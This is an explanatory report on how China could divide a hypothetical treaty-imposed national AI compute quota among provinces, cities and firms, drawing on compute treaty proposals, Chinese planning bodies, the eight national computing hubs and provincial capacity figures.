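# Chinese Provinces and the Division of a National AI Compute Quota

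## What is a national compute quota, and who in China could divide it?

A national compute quota is a ceiling on the computing capacity that one country may hold or use for artificial intelligence. This capacity, called "compute", consists of the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the data centers around them. Researchers who fear very powerful AI have proposed international limits on compute largely because it is countable. AI chips are expensive physical objects that come from a handful of factories, unlike software, which anyone can copy across a border for free.

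Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty allowed China 1,000 EFLOPS, roughly the capacity of a million Nvidia H100s, the standard high-end AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Someone in China would then have to divide this quota. Under province-first allocation, the central government would give a share to each of the 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland, from Guangdong to Ningxia, and they would pass it on to companies in their territory. Under firm-first allocation, it would give shares directly to companies such as Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and the state telecom carriers. It could also combine the two, for example by keeping a central reserve for a few leading laboratories and giving the rest to the provinces. The choice would determine which cities could build data centers, which laboratories could train large models, and which officials had to answer if the country went over its limit.

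No such treaty is in force. International proposals "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and many of them rely on devices, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough. One of the most detailed drafts is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who concede that the political will for it does not exist. Nobody has seen China divide a compute quota, so the evidence has to come from how the country plans computing centers now and how it has divided other national caps.

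### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the kind computers use for scientific work. Engineers measure a training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model, in total FLOP, and hardware speed in FLOP per second. One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP per second, and one EFLOPS is 10^18, or 1,000 PFLOPS. One EFLOPS of hardware running at full speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, though no real data center runs at full speed all the time.

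Chinese official documents measure computing power in EFLOPS, or quintillions of floating-point operations per second. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other central bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* in 2023. Its glossary equates 1 EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million notebook computers. Reaching 1 EFLOPS takes far fewer AI chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rates one H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. At that rate, about 1,010 H100s make 1 EFLOPS.

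An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a cap in EFLOPS is ambiguous unless it specifies the number format. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft avoids this problem by using total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits. For the H100, that gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. If a chip doubles its speed by halving the bits, the product stays the same. MIIT's glossary does not specify a number format, so the plan's national EFLOPS targets do not translate into a definite number of AI chips.

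### Which caps leave something to divide

Many so-called compute caps would give Beijing nothing to divide, because they don't limit the country's total compute. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, for example, applies to each run separately. A country could carry out any number of runs below that limit, and a run in Hangzhou would take nothing away from a run in Shenzhen. Similarly, under a size limit on clusters, meaning groups of chips that work together over a fast network, a country could build as many permitted clusters as it could afford. Such rules would still need a regulator to enforce them, and perhaps a licensing office.

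Domestic users compete for an allowance only when the limit applies to a national total. That total might be the number of AI chips in the country, their combined FLOP per second, or the FLOP they perform in a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which studies research projects rather than countries, distinguishes FLOP caps from hardware caps. A FLOP cap limits total operations, and a regulator could reset it at regular intervals. Researchers can partly get around a hardware cap by running their machines for longer.

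At national scale, the same distinction would change what a province or firm received. Under a hardware cap, a share is a right to own machines. A province that left half its machines idle would be wasting scarce national capacity, and neighboring provinces could reasonably object. Under a yearly budget of operations, idle machines would use up none of the province's share, and it could in principle lend or sell what it had left. But someone would have to meter the use of every large cluster. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* mentions allocating time on a centralized cloud or putting counters on the chips as ways to do this.

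If the quota were a count of chips, with one permit per chip regardless of speed, everyone would want to use their permits on the fastest chips available, and a center that had bought slower domestic chips would get less computing power from its share. A cap on total FLOP per second avoids this problem, provided the treaty specifies the number format used to measure it.

Negotiators could also limit the new chips that a country makes or imports each year. Existing owners would keep the chips they had, and the dispute would be over new ones. This is politically easier at the start because no province has to give anything up, but it rewards whoever built the most before the treaty.

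### What the published proposals would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, while the other four concentrate on verification methods and leave the numbers open. The strict limits on training, above which it is illegal, range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two proposals also set a strict limit on processing speed.

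| Proposal | Strict limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | One training run |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | One training run |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second | Related licenses cover one training run or one operator |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second | The output of one AI model |

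The right-hand column, based on the proposals' own texts, shows whether there is anything to divide. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is severe, since they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility, and a country could have as many of those facilities as inspectors could handle.

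*A Narrow Path* comes from the advocacy group ControlAI. A ControlAI policy brief would require a license for each training run above 10^25 FLOP, and another for any cloud provider or data center that operates above 10^17 FLOP per second. These licenses apply to individual developers and operators, and the brief's licensing provisions set no national total.

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) asks governments to limit the total compute behind any output of an AI model, and the rate at which a model produces its outputs. Its appendix explains that for an ordinary model this rate is approximately the speed of the whole cluster running it. The proposed rate limit is 10^20 FLOP per second, or 100 EFLOPS. MIIT's plan set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power in China by 2025, with 35 percent of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, suited to AI. The two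 figures may use different number formats, so the comparison is loose, but a limit that lets one model use about as much capacity as China had planned for all its AI users clearly serves a different purpose from a national quota.

A proposal's title doesn't reliably show what it would restrict. Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023, and its main provision would ban developing AI systems above a threshold.

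*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest thing to a rule for dividing a national share, though it concerns chip manufacturing. The paper proposes a ceiling on the world's output of high-performance chips. Under an international agreement, countries or blocs would "allocate production quotas to domestic manufacturers". The proposal cites as models OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, which sets output for each member state, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to projected legitimate need. Together, these give a two-stage scheme in which an international body sets quotas for states and each state sets quotas for companies, with no role for regions.

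That passage is of limited use for China in two ways. It is about who may make chips, whereas a compute quota governs who may have or use them. Its examples of producing countries and blocs are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China fits better under the proposal's export controls, which would limit how many chips particular buyers and destinations could receive. A ceiling on sales to China would create a kind of national total, but only for imports. Chips from Chinese factories would fall outside it unless the production ceiling also covered them.

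The leading drafts do not contain a national quota, but how one would be divided is still worth studying, partly because arms control treaties commonly set national totals. The annotations to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft cite the 1991 START treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, and the Washington Naval Treaty, which listed by name the ships to be scrapped. Those caps raised no question about provinces, because the national government owned every warhead and battleship. AI chips, however, belong to private companies, state carriers, universities and local governments. If negotiators applied the START formula to compute, dividing the quota domestically would be a new problem that the precedents would not help solve.

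Limits on clusters would also force some regional choices. Under the same draft, each country must gather every cluster above the 16-chip line into declared facilities within 120 days and submit a register of them. It must not spread its chips over so many sites that inspectors cannot cover them, and it must consolidate further on request. Some cities would keep their computing centers while others lost theirs, so Beijing would be dividing sites instead of EFLOPS and negotiating with much the same provinces.

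The drafts barely specify who should do this inside a country. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, each party must create or empower a domestic agency to police forbidden research, but the articles on chips put the duty on the country as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis, and leave the question of who runs the control regime to separate research. Treaties normally bind states and let them arrange their own affairs, so China's existing government institutions would handle a Chinese quota, whatever its drafters had pictured.

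China would also have to divide the quota more than once, because each revision of the national total would reopen the argument over shares. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect regulators to revise any fixed threshold because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same hardware every year. The researchers would also let governments adjust chip quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

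### The Chinese bodies that could do the dividing

The State Council is China's cabinet, headed by the premier. It works under the leadership of the Communist Party, whose Politburo would certainly make the large decisions about a treaty on AI. A province has the same formal rank as a ministry, so a ministry cannot simply order a provincial government to accept a share of the quota, but the State Council can. Any division that took capacity away from unwilling provinces would need the State Council's authority, even if a ministry had calculated the shares.

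The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) would probably calculate each province's share. The NDRC, a descendant of the State Planning Commission, drafts the five-year plans, reviews large investment projects and has long experience of setting energy targets for provinces. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 under the NDRC's supervision, took over much of the planning of digital infrastructure, including the effort to link the country's data centers into one network. If Beijing wanted to set up a quota office quickly, these two bodies would have the most suitable staff.

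MIIT has a rival claim because it regulates the telecom carriers and the data-center industry and was the lead author of the 2023 plan for computing power. Several other agencies helped write the plan, including the Party's cyberspace office, the ministries for education and health, the central bank, and the commission that supervises companies owned by the central government. The NDRC was not a co-author, although it had led the main program for locating data centers only the year before. The commission for state-owned companies supervises China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, so Beijing could use it to give a quota to three of the country's large operators of computing centers without involving a province.

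Below the central government are the provinces, then some 330 cities and other prefecture-level units, then more than 2,800 counties and urban districts. Most central ministries have counterparts at each level, which answer to both the ministry and the local government. A provincial development and reform commission, for example, takes professional guidance from the NDRC, but the provincial government controls its budget and senior appointments, so the province usually prevails when the two disagree. The provincial offices that regulate telecoms are an exception because they report directly to MIIT. They would give Beijing a narrow channel into the provinces, outside local leaders' control.

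Cities and counties would be hard to leave out, even though they have no obvious role in a treaty scheme. They control the land for a data center and many of its permits, and they often own a stake in it through a local state company. A firm needs a site to use its quota, so even if it received its share directly from Beijing, it would still need the local government's agreement.

Firm-first allocation also requires somebody to know which firms hold the chips, and outsiders do not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced most of the world's AI chips to particular companies but could assign 1.12 million of them only to "China". Chinese regulators surely know more, but if they don't know enough to manage a list of companies themselves, they would have to rely on provincial governments to compile it.

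### The eight hubs

China already has one official plan for where computing power should go. In February 2022 the NDRC and three other central bodies launched East Data, West Computing, a program to concentrate data centers in eight national hubs. Most customers are on the coast, where land and electricity are expensive, while the interior has cheap power and, in places, a cool climate that saves on air conditioning. Work that needs an instant response stays near the users. Storage, backup and long calculations such as model training can be done inland, with fast fiber carrying the data.

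Four of the hubs serve large urban regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, and Chengdu-Chongqing in the southwest. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Under MIIT's 2023 plan, the urban hubs are to build "in an orderly manner" in support of regional development strategies, while the western hubs are to keep building clusters and make better use of existing facilities. New AI centers are to be concentrated in the western hubs and in places that already have a strong AI industry, a description that could cover many cities.

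The eight hubs offer an existing basis for dividing a quota, but they match China's administrative divisions poorly. Three of them cross provincial borders, and the Yangtze River Delta alone includes Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. These three hubs have no government of their own to receive a share and answer for it. Together, the eight hubs touch 14 of the 31 mainland provinces, so a division by hub would leave 17 with nothing unless Beijing provided for them separately. The Greater Bay Area raises a further question because Hong Kong and Macao have their own legal systems, and a treaty would have to say whether their chips count toward China's total.

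### How a plan target reaches a county

If Beijing did allocate a compute quota through the provinces, it could follow a familiar procedure. China's legislature approves a national plan every five years, and the current one, the fifteenth, covers 2026 to 2030. Since the eleventh plan, which began in 2006, planners have distinguished two kinds of target. "Anticipatory" targets, such as economic growth, state what the government expects and hopes the market will deliver. "Binding" targets, such as cuts in energy use per unit of output, are obligations on governments, and these are the targets Beijing breaks down by province.

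The State Council, or a ministry acting with its approval, sets a target for each province after bargaining with provincial governments, which cite their income level, mix of industries and past achievements. Each provincial government then divides its target among its cities, and the cities divide theirs among counties. Officials may also set targets for individual large companies. At each step, the leaders of the lower government typically sign a letter of responsibility for the target. Their superiors check the results and include the score in the evaluations that affect promotion.

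Each level of government in China has tended to set higher growth targets for the level below than it received from above, partly as insurance and partly to impress. A compute quota would be a ceiling, so a careful province would instead hand out somewhat less than it received and keep the rest in reserve against overruns. It is far from obvious that provincial leaders would do this with something as desirable as AI capacity.

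The United States has also divided national quotas by region. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the US farm law of 1933, which paid farmers to plant less, as a parallel for enforcing chip quotas. Its 1938 successor is a closer parallel for regional division, because the federal government set a national acreage for crops such as wheat, then divided it among states, counties and finally farms.

China's compute targets have so far worked differently from binding targets. MIIT's plan sets yearly national figures for total computing power (220 EFLOPS in 2023, 260 in 2024 and 300 in 2025) and for the number of intelligent computing centers, the official term for data centers built around AI chips (30, 40 and 50). Its table of indicators does not break these figures down by province. The plan encourages local governments to write their own implementation plans to suit local conditions, but does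 not require their figures to add up to the national ones. The 2025 target for computing power is also a minimum, since the stated aim is for capacity to "exceed 300 EFLOPS", so a province that built twice as much as expected would have helped to meet it.

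## Where is China's AI computing capacity, and who controls it?

At the end of September 2026, China had 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, which counts AI chips but not ordinary servers. A senior MIIT official announced this total, the newest available, in October and said capacity had grown 146 percent in a year, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, an article by 周 and 赵 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. A treaty quota of 1,000 EFLOPS would cover less than two-fifths of this capacity, so officials would have to decide whose machines to switch off.

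The growth rate announced in October implies that China had about 1,050 EFLOPS of AI capacity in September 2025, ten times the target in MIIT's 2023 plan, although a change in number format may explain part of the gap. The plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026).

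Three central agencies published national totals during 2026 that are not quite consistent. China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) reports the NDRC's figure for March, and its *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports MIIT's for June. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports the July figure, which an official of the National Data Administration gave at a trade fair.

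| End of month, 2026 | Agency | Intelligent computing capacity | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | NDRC | 1,882 EFLOPS | 150% |
| June | MIIT | 2,185 EFLOPS | 177% |
| July | National Data Administration | 2,450 EFLOPS | not given |
| September | MIIT | 2,592 EFLOPS | 146% |

The National Data Administration's July figure looks too high for the series. MIIT's totals rose by 407 EFLOPS between June and September, or about 136 a month, which would put the total at the end of July near 2,320 EFLOPS. The National Data Administration reported 130 EFLOPS more than that. Builders may have finished an unusual number of centers in July, but it seems more likely that the two agencies count differently. Only the July figure came with a number format, FP16.

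Outside researchers have reached estimates similar to the official total by other methods. That total, 2,592 EFLOPS, equals about 2.6 million H100s at the H100's 16-bit speed. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, domestic production, reports of smuggling and rented Western cloud capacity, and got about 2.7 million. A ChinaTalk colleague who had not seen this result estimated how much compute Chinese AI workloads need and got 2.8 million, but conceded that both of them could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Zakaria's figure is not directly comparable to the official total, because it includes chips in Western clouds and converts every chip to H100s by its 8-bit speed.

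### Which places hold it

高 and 向 reported that more than 85 percent of the capacity is in the eight national hubs and three newer zones where planners coordinate data centers with the power supply. The rest of the country has under 370 EFLOPS. The National Data Administration did not say how much each hub holds, so working out provincial shares requires piecing together local announcements.

Inner Mongolia claims the largest total. In mid-2026 it had 315,000 PFLOPS of computing power, 297,000 of it for AI, according to *算力规模全国第一后* (2026), an article on 内蒙古新闻网, the region's official news site. That AI capacity is 13.6 percent of MIIT's national total for the same date, in a region with less than 2 percent of the country's people. Nearly all of the region's computing power is in Hohhot, the regional capital, and Ulanqab, which lies between Hohhot and Beijing. Their reported totals, 150,000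 and 165,000 PFLOPS, add up to exactly the regional figure. That would leave nothing for Inner Mongolia's ten other cities and leagues, so the figures are probably rounded or incomplete.

A city's share of national AI computing capacity depends on the dates and definitions used to calculate it. Hohhot had just over 125,000 PFLOPS in operation in June 2026, more than 96 percent of it intelligent computing capacity, according to 新华社's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026), a Xinhua feature. The national totals count only intelligent capacity, so the right numerator is about 120,000 PFLOPS, or 120 EFLOPS. Dividing this by the national total for the end of June gives 5.5 percent. A city official who divided the full 125,000 PFLOPS by the March total, the latest published when the feature appeared, would get 6.6 percent. Under a quota of 1,000 EFLOPS, the difference would equal the capacity of more than 11,000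 H100s.

Ulanqab seems to have made this sort of calculation already. Its vice mayor put the city's 165,000 PFLOPS at 8.7 percent of the national total, which implies a total of about 1.9 million PFLOPS. That is close to the national figure for March, but the city's figure is for the middle of the year. Ulanqab's share of the June total is 7.6 percent, and slightly less without the city's non-AI servers. The city's figure may also include unfinished projects, because the vice mayor gave it together with a count of 89 signed projects.

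The date of measurement would matter even if everyone used the same definitions, because capacity is growing much faster in some cities than in others. Hohhot reported 211,000 PFLOPS by early December 2026, over 97 percent of it intelligent computing, according to 证券时报's *呼和浩特深耕绿色算力新赛道*, which reprints a People's Daily article. The city's capacity had grown by about 69 percent in under six months. If national capacity kept rising at its summer pace, Hohhot's share rose from 5.5 percent in June to about 7 percent in December. A treaty that fixed shares by existing capacity would have to choose a reference date, and Hohhot would benefit from a later one.

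Some of the local figures contain plain mistakes. The Xinhua feature describes an AI center that China Mobile runs in Hohhot, with about 20,000 AI chips and a capacity of 6.7 EFLOPS. The December article gives the same number of chips but a capacity of more than 20 EFLOPS. Each chip would then be about as fast as an H100, which is hard to believe when 89 percent of them are Chinese-made. The larger number was probably the total for China Mobile's whole Hohhot campus, which was 20.1 EFLOPS in August, according to *【弘扬蒙古马精神】从“中国云谷”到“绿色算力高地* (2026) in 内蒙古日报, the regional Party newspaper. In a treaty declaration, this error would have added 13 EFLOPS to the national count.

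Other provinces lead on other measures. People's Daily cites a 2026 analysis that places Hebei, Jiangsu, Guangdong, Shanghai and Beijing among the leaders in "overall computing capacity", and does not mention Inner Mongolia. The analysis presumably measures more than the number of chips. All five belong to the three coastal hubs, so a formula based on that ranking would favor the coast, while one based on installed AI capacity would favor Inner Mongolia.

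### Host, owner and tenant

The provincial figures are based on where machines are located. But the province that hosts a data center often has no ownership claim to it, and the company that owns the building may not use it. A quota could apply to the host province, the owner of the building or the chips, or the tenant that runs AI models on those chips.

A data center's landlord, chip owner and tenant can all be based outside the province that hosts it, as may be the case at a large campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) tracks the campus through satellite images. VNET, a data-center landlord based in Beijing, signed the deal for it in 2024 with Ulanqab's city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, part of a group owned by the Shandong provincial government. The chips are probably Huawei's, and Epoch AI thinks ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok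 and the chatbot Doubao, may both own and use them, though it labels this as speculative. The campus would count against Inner Mongolia's share if the quota were assigned by the location of the building, but against Beijing's if it were assigned by the user's head office and ByteDance is the user.

Epoch AI estimates that this site holds the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, or about 122 EFLOPS at 16 bits, and expects it to hold three times as much in late 2027. The present figure is more than 5 percent of the official national total for June, about as much as all of Hohhot reported that month, and about three-quarters of what Ulanqab reported. Unless this one campus accounts for most of Ulanqab's computing, either Epoch AI's estimate is too high or the city's count is too low.

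The best national survey of data-center owners and tenants is *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). It tracked more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators and found more than 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity in China. That is under half of the 56 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have at the end of 2026, but more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. About 20 more gigawatts have delivery dates, and companies have announced about another 30.

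ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of the delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. The state telecom carriers, which held most of the market in the 2010s, still own a third. These shares can overlap, because a ByteDance server in a China Telecom building would count toward both. A quota allocated to building owners would give the carriers about a third and ByteDance almost nothing, while one allocated to tenants would make ByteDance the largest single recipient.

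SemiAnalysis sells the data behind these estimates, and its article previews the product, so it has a commercial reason to present other people's numbers as unreliable. The article points out that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Buyers can check individual buildings but outsiders cannot, which gives the firm some reason to be careful. SemiAnalysis's estimates also measure the power capacity of all data centers, including those full of ordinary servers. The Ulanqab campus has about 1 percent of the national total measured in gigawatts but more than 5 percent measured in EFLOPS, so ByteDance's share of the AI chips could be quite different from its fifth of the power.

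Other companies can come between the owner of the chips and the final user. Xuanwu Zhisuan, a private firm in Hohhot, has a cluster of 40,000 chips, and its customers include all three state carriers, according to 内蒙古日报. The carriers are among the country's biggest owners of data centers, but they also rent computing power from this smaller company. They would therefore appear on both a list of owners and a list of users, with different amounts on each. Epoch AI keeps separate databases of who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats both ownership and use as important influences on how AI develops.

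Tenants are often in a different province from the machines they use. According to 内蒙古新闻网, Ulanqab's vice mayor said that 65,000 of the city's 165,000 PFLOPS served overflow demand from Beijing. Chongqing sends data 2,000 kilometers to Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight hubs, to train models using electricity from wind and solar, and the finished models return to Chongqing for use in its industries. In Guangdong, a cluster in Shaoguan processes data from Hong Kong and Macao and returns the results. Both examples come from 央视新闻's *视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. In each case, two governments could plausibly claim the capacity as their own.

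Little of this traffic seems to pass through official exchanges. Hohhot's trading platform, which has links to Beijing, Chongqing, Guizhou, Suzhou and Wuhu, handled 126 million yuan of business between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua. By comparison, China Mobile's Hohhot campus alone is to cost about 40 billion yuan. Private leases probably account for most of the computing power that crosses provincial borders, and a regulator who wanted to assign capacity to those who use it would need to see those contracts.

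Chinese companies also use chips outside China. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-center capacity that the big Chinese technology firms lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of AI chips they rent from Western cloud companies. A cap on chips in China would cover none of this overseas capacity. If the cap instead applied to all the computing Chinese firms use, a division by host province could not assign the overseas share to any province.

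Beijing directly monitors part of the country's AI computing capacity. In July 2026 a national monitoring platform covered 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS that the National Data Administration counted, or 59 percent. The remaining 1,000 or so EFLOPS equaled the country's entire AI capacity less than a year earlier. MIIT announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, but this may mean that some monitoring now reaches every region, not that it covers every chip.

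### Is there too much computing power or too little?

Whether provinces would fight over a quota depends partly on whether they have spare capacity, and the evidence on that seems contradictory. Early in 2025 most reports described a glut. According to TechSpot, companies had announced over 500 new data-center projects in 2023 and 2024 and had completed at least 150 by the end of 2024. Government directives and private investment both encouraged the boom. AIwire (2025) reported that many of the new buildings stood empty and that Chinese news outlets put the unused share of new computing resources as high as 80 percent. Both accounts summarize the same investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, so they are one piece of evidence. In July 2025 Reuters separately reported that many centers ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

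By 2026 the complaints were mostly about a shortage of compute. Xie Rendong, a deputy general manager at Tencent's cloud business for the financial industry, told a conference in November that demand was growing three times as fast as supply and that rentals had risen 62 percent in the first quarter, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Tencent sells computing power and gains from a sense of scarcity, but builders also acted as if compute was short. At Zhongwei, in the western region of Ningxia, they planned to work through the winter because orders had grown so much, according to *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026) from CCTV's website, 央视网.

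One explanation is that the 2025 figures are out of date. MIIT's growth rate implies that China had about 790 EFLOPS of AI capacity in June 2025, so at least two-thirds of the capacity in place in September 2026 did not exist when Reuters published its estimate. A low utilization rate at the old centers is weak evidence of how heavily the new ones are used.

Yet the shortage and the glut existed at the same time. DeepSeek's chief executive complained repeatedly of too little compute while other companies could not find tenants. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* discussed this puzzle soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Everlyn and colleagues also find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity in 2026. They trace both to an industry that first built for many small customers and then had to serve a few enormous ones.

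Computing power is not fully interchangeable. At the same November conference, Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, described three mismatches between supply and demand. The first is in the type of chip and how it is connected. Training a large model takes a big cluster of fast chips joined by a fast network, whereas answering users' questions, known as inference, can run on small groups of chips. A city's ten small, separate clusters may together have as many EFLOPS as a laboratory needs and still be useless to it for training. The second mismatch is in time, because centers that are full at peak hours sit idle at night, and few operators offer cheaper rates to shift the work. The third is in location, because customers are concentrated in regions that are short of electricity rather than in those where it is cheap.

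The two sides also measure different things. The rack-up rate is the share of racks that hold equipment. Zheng would also measure how much of that equipment customers have taken and how much of it is steadily doing productive work. For example, a center might have equipment in 80 percent of its racks, with 70 percent of the chips rented and the rented chips busy 45 percent of the time. It could truthfully report a rack-up rate of 80 percent, although its chips would be doing only about 32 percent of the work they could (0.70 × 0.45). China Mobile's Hohhot campus had equipment in 23,400 of its 28,900 racks in August 2026, a rack-up rate of 81 percent, but that rate doesn't measure how busy the chips were.

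The official national figure has this problem too. People's Daily reported that "computing facilities" across China had a utilization rate of 71.4 percent in June 2026, but did not define the rate. If it measures the share of racks in use, many chips could still be idle. It also covers facilities of every kind, so a busy bank data center would raise the average even if AI chips in Gansu were idle. These definitions affect local governments now that the NDRC restricts approvals for new data centers.

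Under a hardware cap, idle chips would count toward the quota, but empty racks would not. Beijing could take idle chips from a province without much harm to anyone's research. But much of the vacancy in Chinese data centers is probably empty racks, because builders can finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year while American export controls limit the supply of chips. A province with a high vacancy rate might have few chips to give up and plenty of room for chips from elsewhere.

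## Why do provinces and cities compete to build computing centers?

In July 2026, the city of Dongguan, in Guangdong, announced that it would invest 100 billion yuan in a computing park in Shatian, a small coastal town. The park is planned to fill a barren island by 2030. By then, Jiashan, a Zhejiang county bordering Shanghai, had already opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan center, with 15 of a planned 30 EFLOPS. Chen (2026) points out in *Backlash vs boom* that Chinese towns are competing for data centers while American towns fight them, and that some big Chinese cities are losing projects to counties.

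Investment in intelligent computing infrastructure reached 728.8 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, but only 13.6 percent of the projects were operating, according to Wu (2026), in *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition*. Another 71.6 percent were still in planning or preparation. Officials still expect to gain something from announcing a project, and the most obvious possible benefit is tax revenue.

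### Tax

The central government takes half of value-added tax (VAT), which firms pay on their sales minus their purchases, and 60 percent of corporate income tax. Local governments keep the rest, and each province decides how to split its share with cities and counties. Local governments also keep all of the property tax on business premises and the urban land use tax.

How much tax a province keeps from a computing center can depend as much on where the company is registered as on where its machines are. Suppose a center in Ulanqab earns a taxable profit of 100 million yuan and pays the standard rate of 25 percent. If the center is a separate company registered in Ulanqab, 15 million yuan goes to the central treasury and 10 million stays in Inner Mongolia. If it is the only branch of a company with its head office in Shanghai, Inner Mongolia gets 5 million of that 10 million under a national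 formula, Shanghai gets 2.5 million, and the rest goes into a pool for all regions.

A company with several branches divides the branches' half according to their revenue, payroll and assets. A data center has large assets but very little payroll. Some internal support units, such as warehouses and in-house research departments, get no share, and a company could argue that a data center serving only its parent is one of them. Local governments therefore have good reason to insist that an investor set up a local subsidiary.

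Local governments are likely to collect little VAT from computing centers for years. A firm that buys 4 billion yuan of servers pays 13 percent VAT on them, or 520 million yuan, and can subtract this from the VAT it owes later. If it rents out 1 billion yuan of computing power a year at 6 percent, the rate for information services, it owes 60 million yuan a year before the credit. The credit would cover the VAT on more than eight years of sales, longer than the servers are likely to last.

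A computing center seems more useful to a city for attracting other taxpayers than as a taxpayer itself. A software company that moves to a city for cheap compute brings office workers, whose income tax the city shares, and perhaps taxable profits. But the city gains these only if the company actually moves there and stays. *警惕算力招商内卷* (Liaowang, 2026), a Xinhua magazine report on using compute to attract investment, describes companies that set up a branch just to collect the subsidy.

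### Careers

The best-known explanation of local competition in China is that leaders compete for promotion. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li Hongbin and Zhou Li-An, 2005) found that, from 1979 to 1995, top provincial leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu Chenggang, 2011) built a wider theory on this. Beijing controls appointments while regional governments run most of the economy, so Beijing can make the regions compete and reward the winners. Each leader therefore has a reason to copy a neighbor's successful project quickly.

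Later studies found much weaker links between growth and promotion. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no evidence that the Party gave higher rank to leaders with strong growth records. Education, the revenue a province collected and ties to senior leaders mattered more. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, found that growth helped provincial leaders who already had connections at the top. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, found that performance mattered more at lower levels of government than for provincial leaders. The effect is uncertain even for cities, since Michael Wiebe did not find a robust effect when he replicated earlier work on prefecture-level promotion.

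The hope of being promoted for economic growth is a doubtful explanation of what provincial governors do, and a somewhat better one for county leaders. Officials may still act on the belief that growth earns promotion, even if it is false. In the Yangtze Delta, officials told Liaowang that they knew they should build only what they could afford, but worried about missing an opportunity or falling behind "brother cities". One manufacturing city with little demand for compute copied its neighbors by offering compute vouchers, but could not give them all away.

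Computing centers also give officials results that are easy to report. The commentary *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) argues that officials turn Beijing's goal of self-reliance in computing into a construction target because the goal itself is hard to demonstrate locally. They can add up the investment, count the racks and cut a ribbon. The commentary calls this a local tournament in which officials are judged on money spent and PFLOPS installed, while companies care about the cost of useful work. It offers no evidence from personnel files, but the incentive it describes fits the number of half-empty centers.

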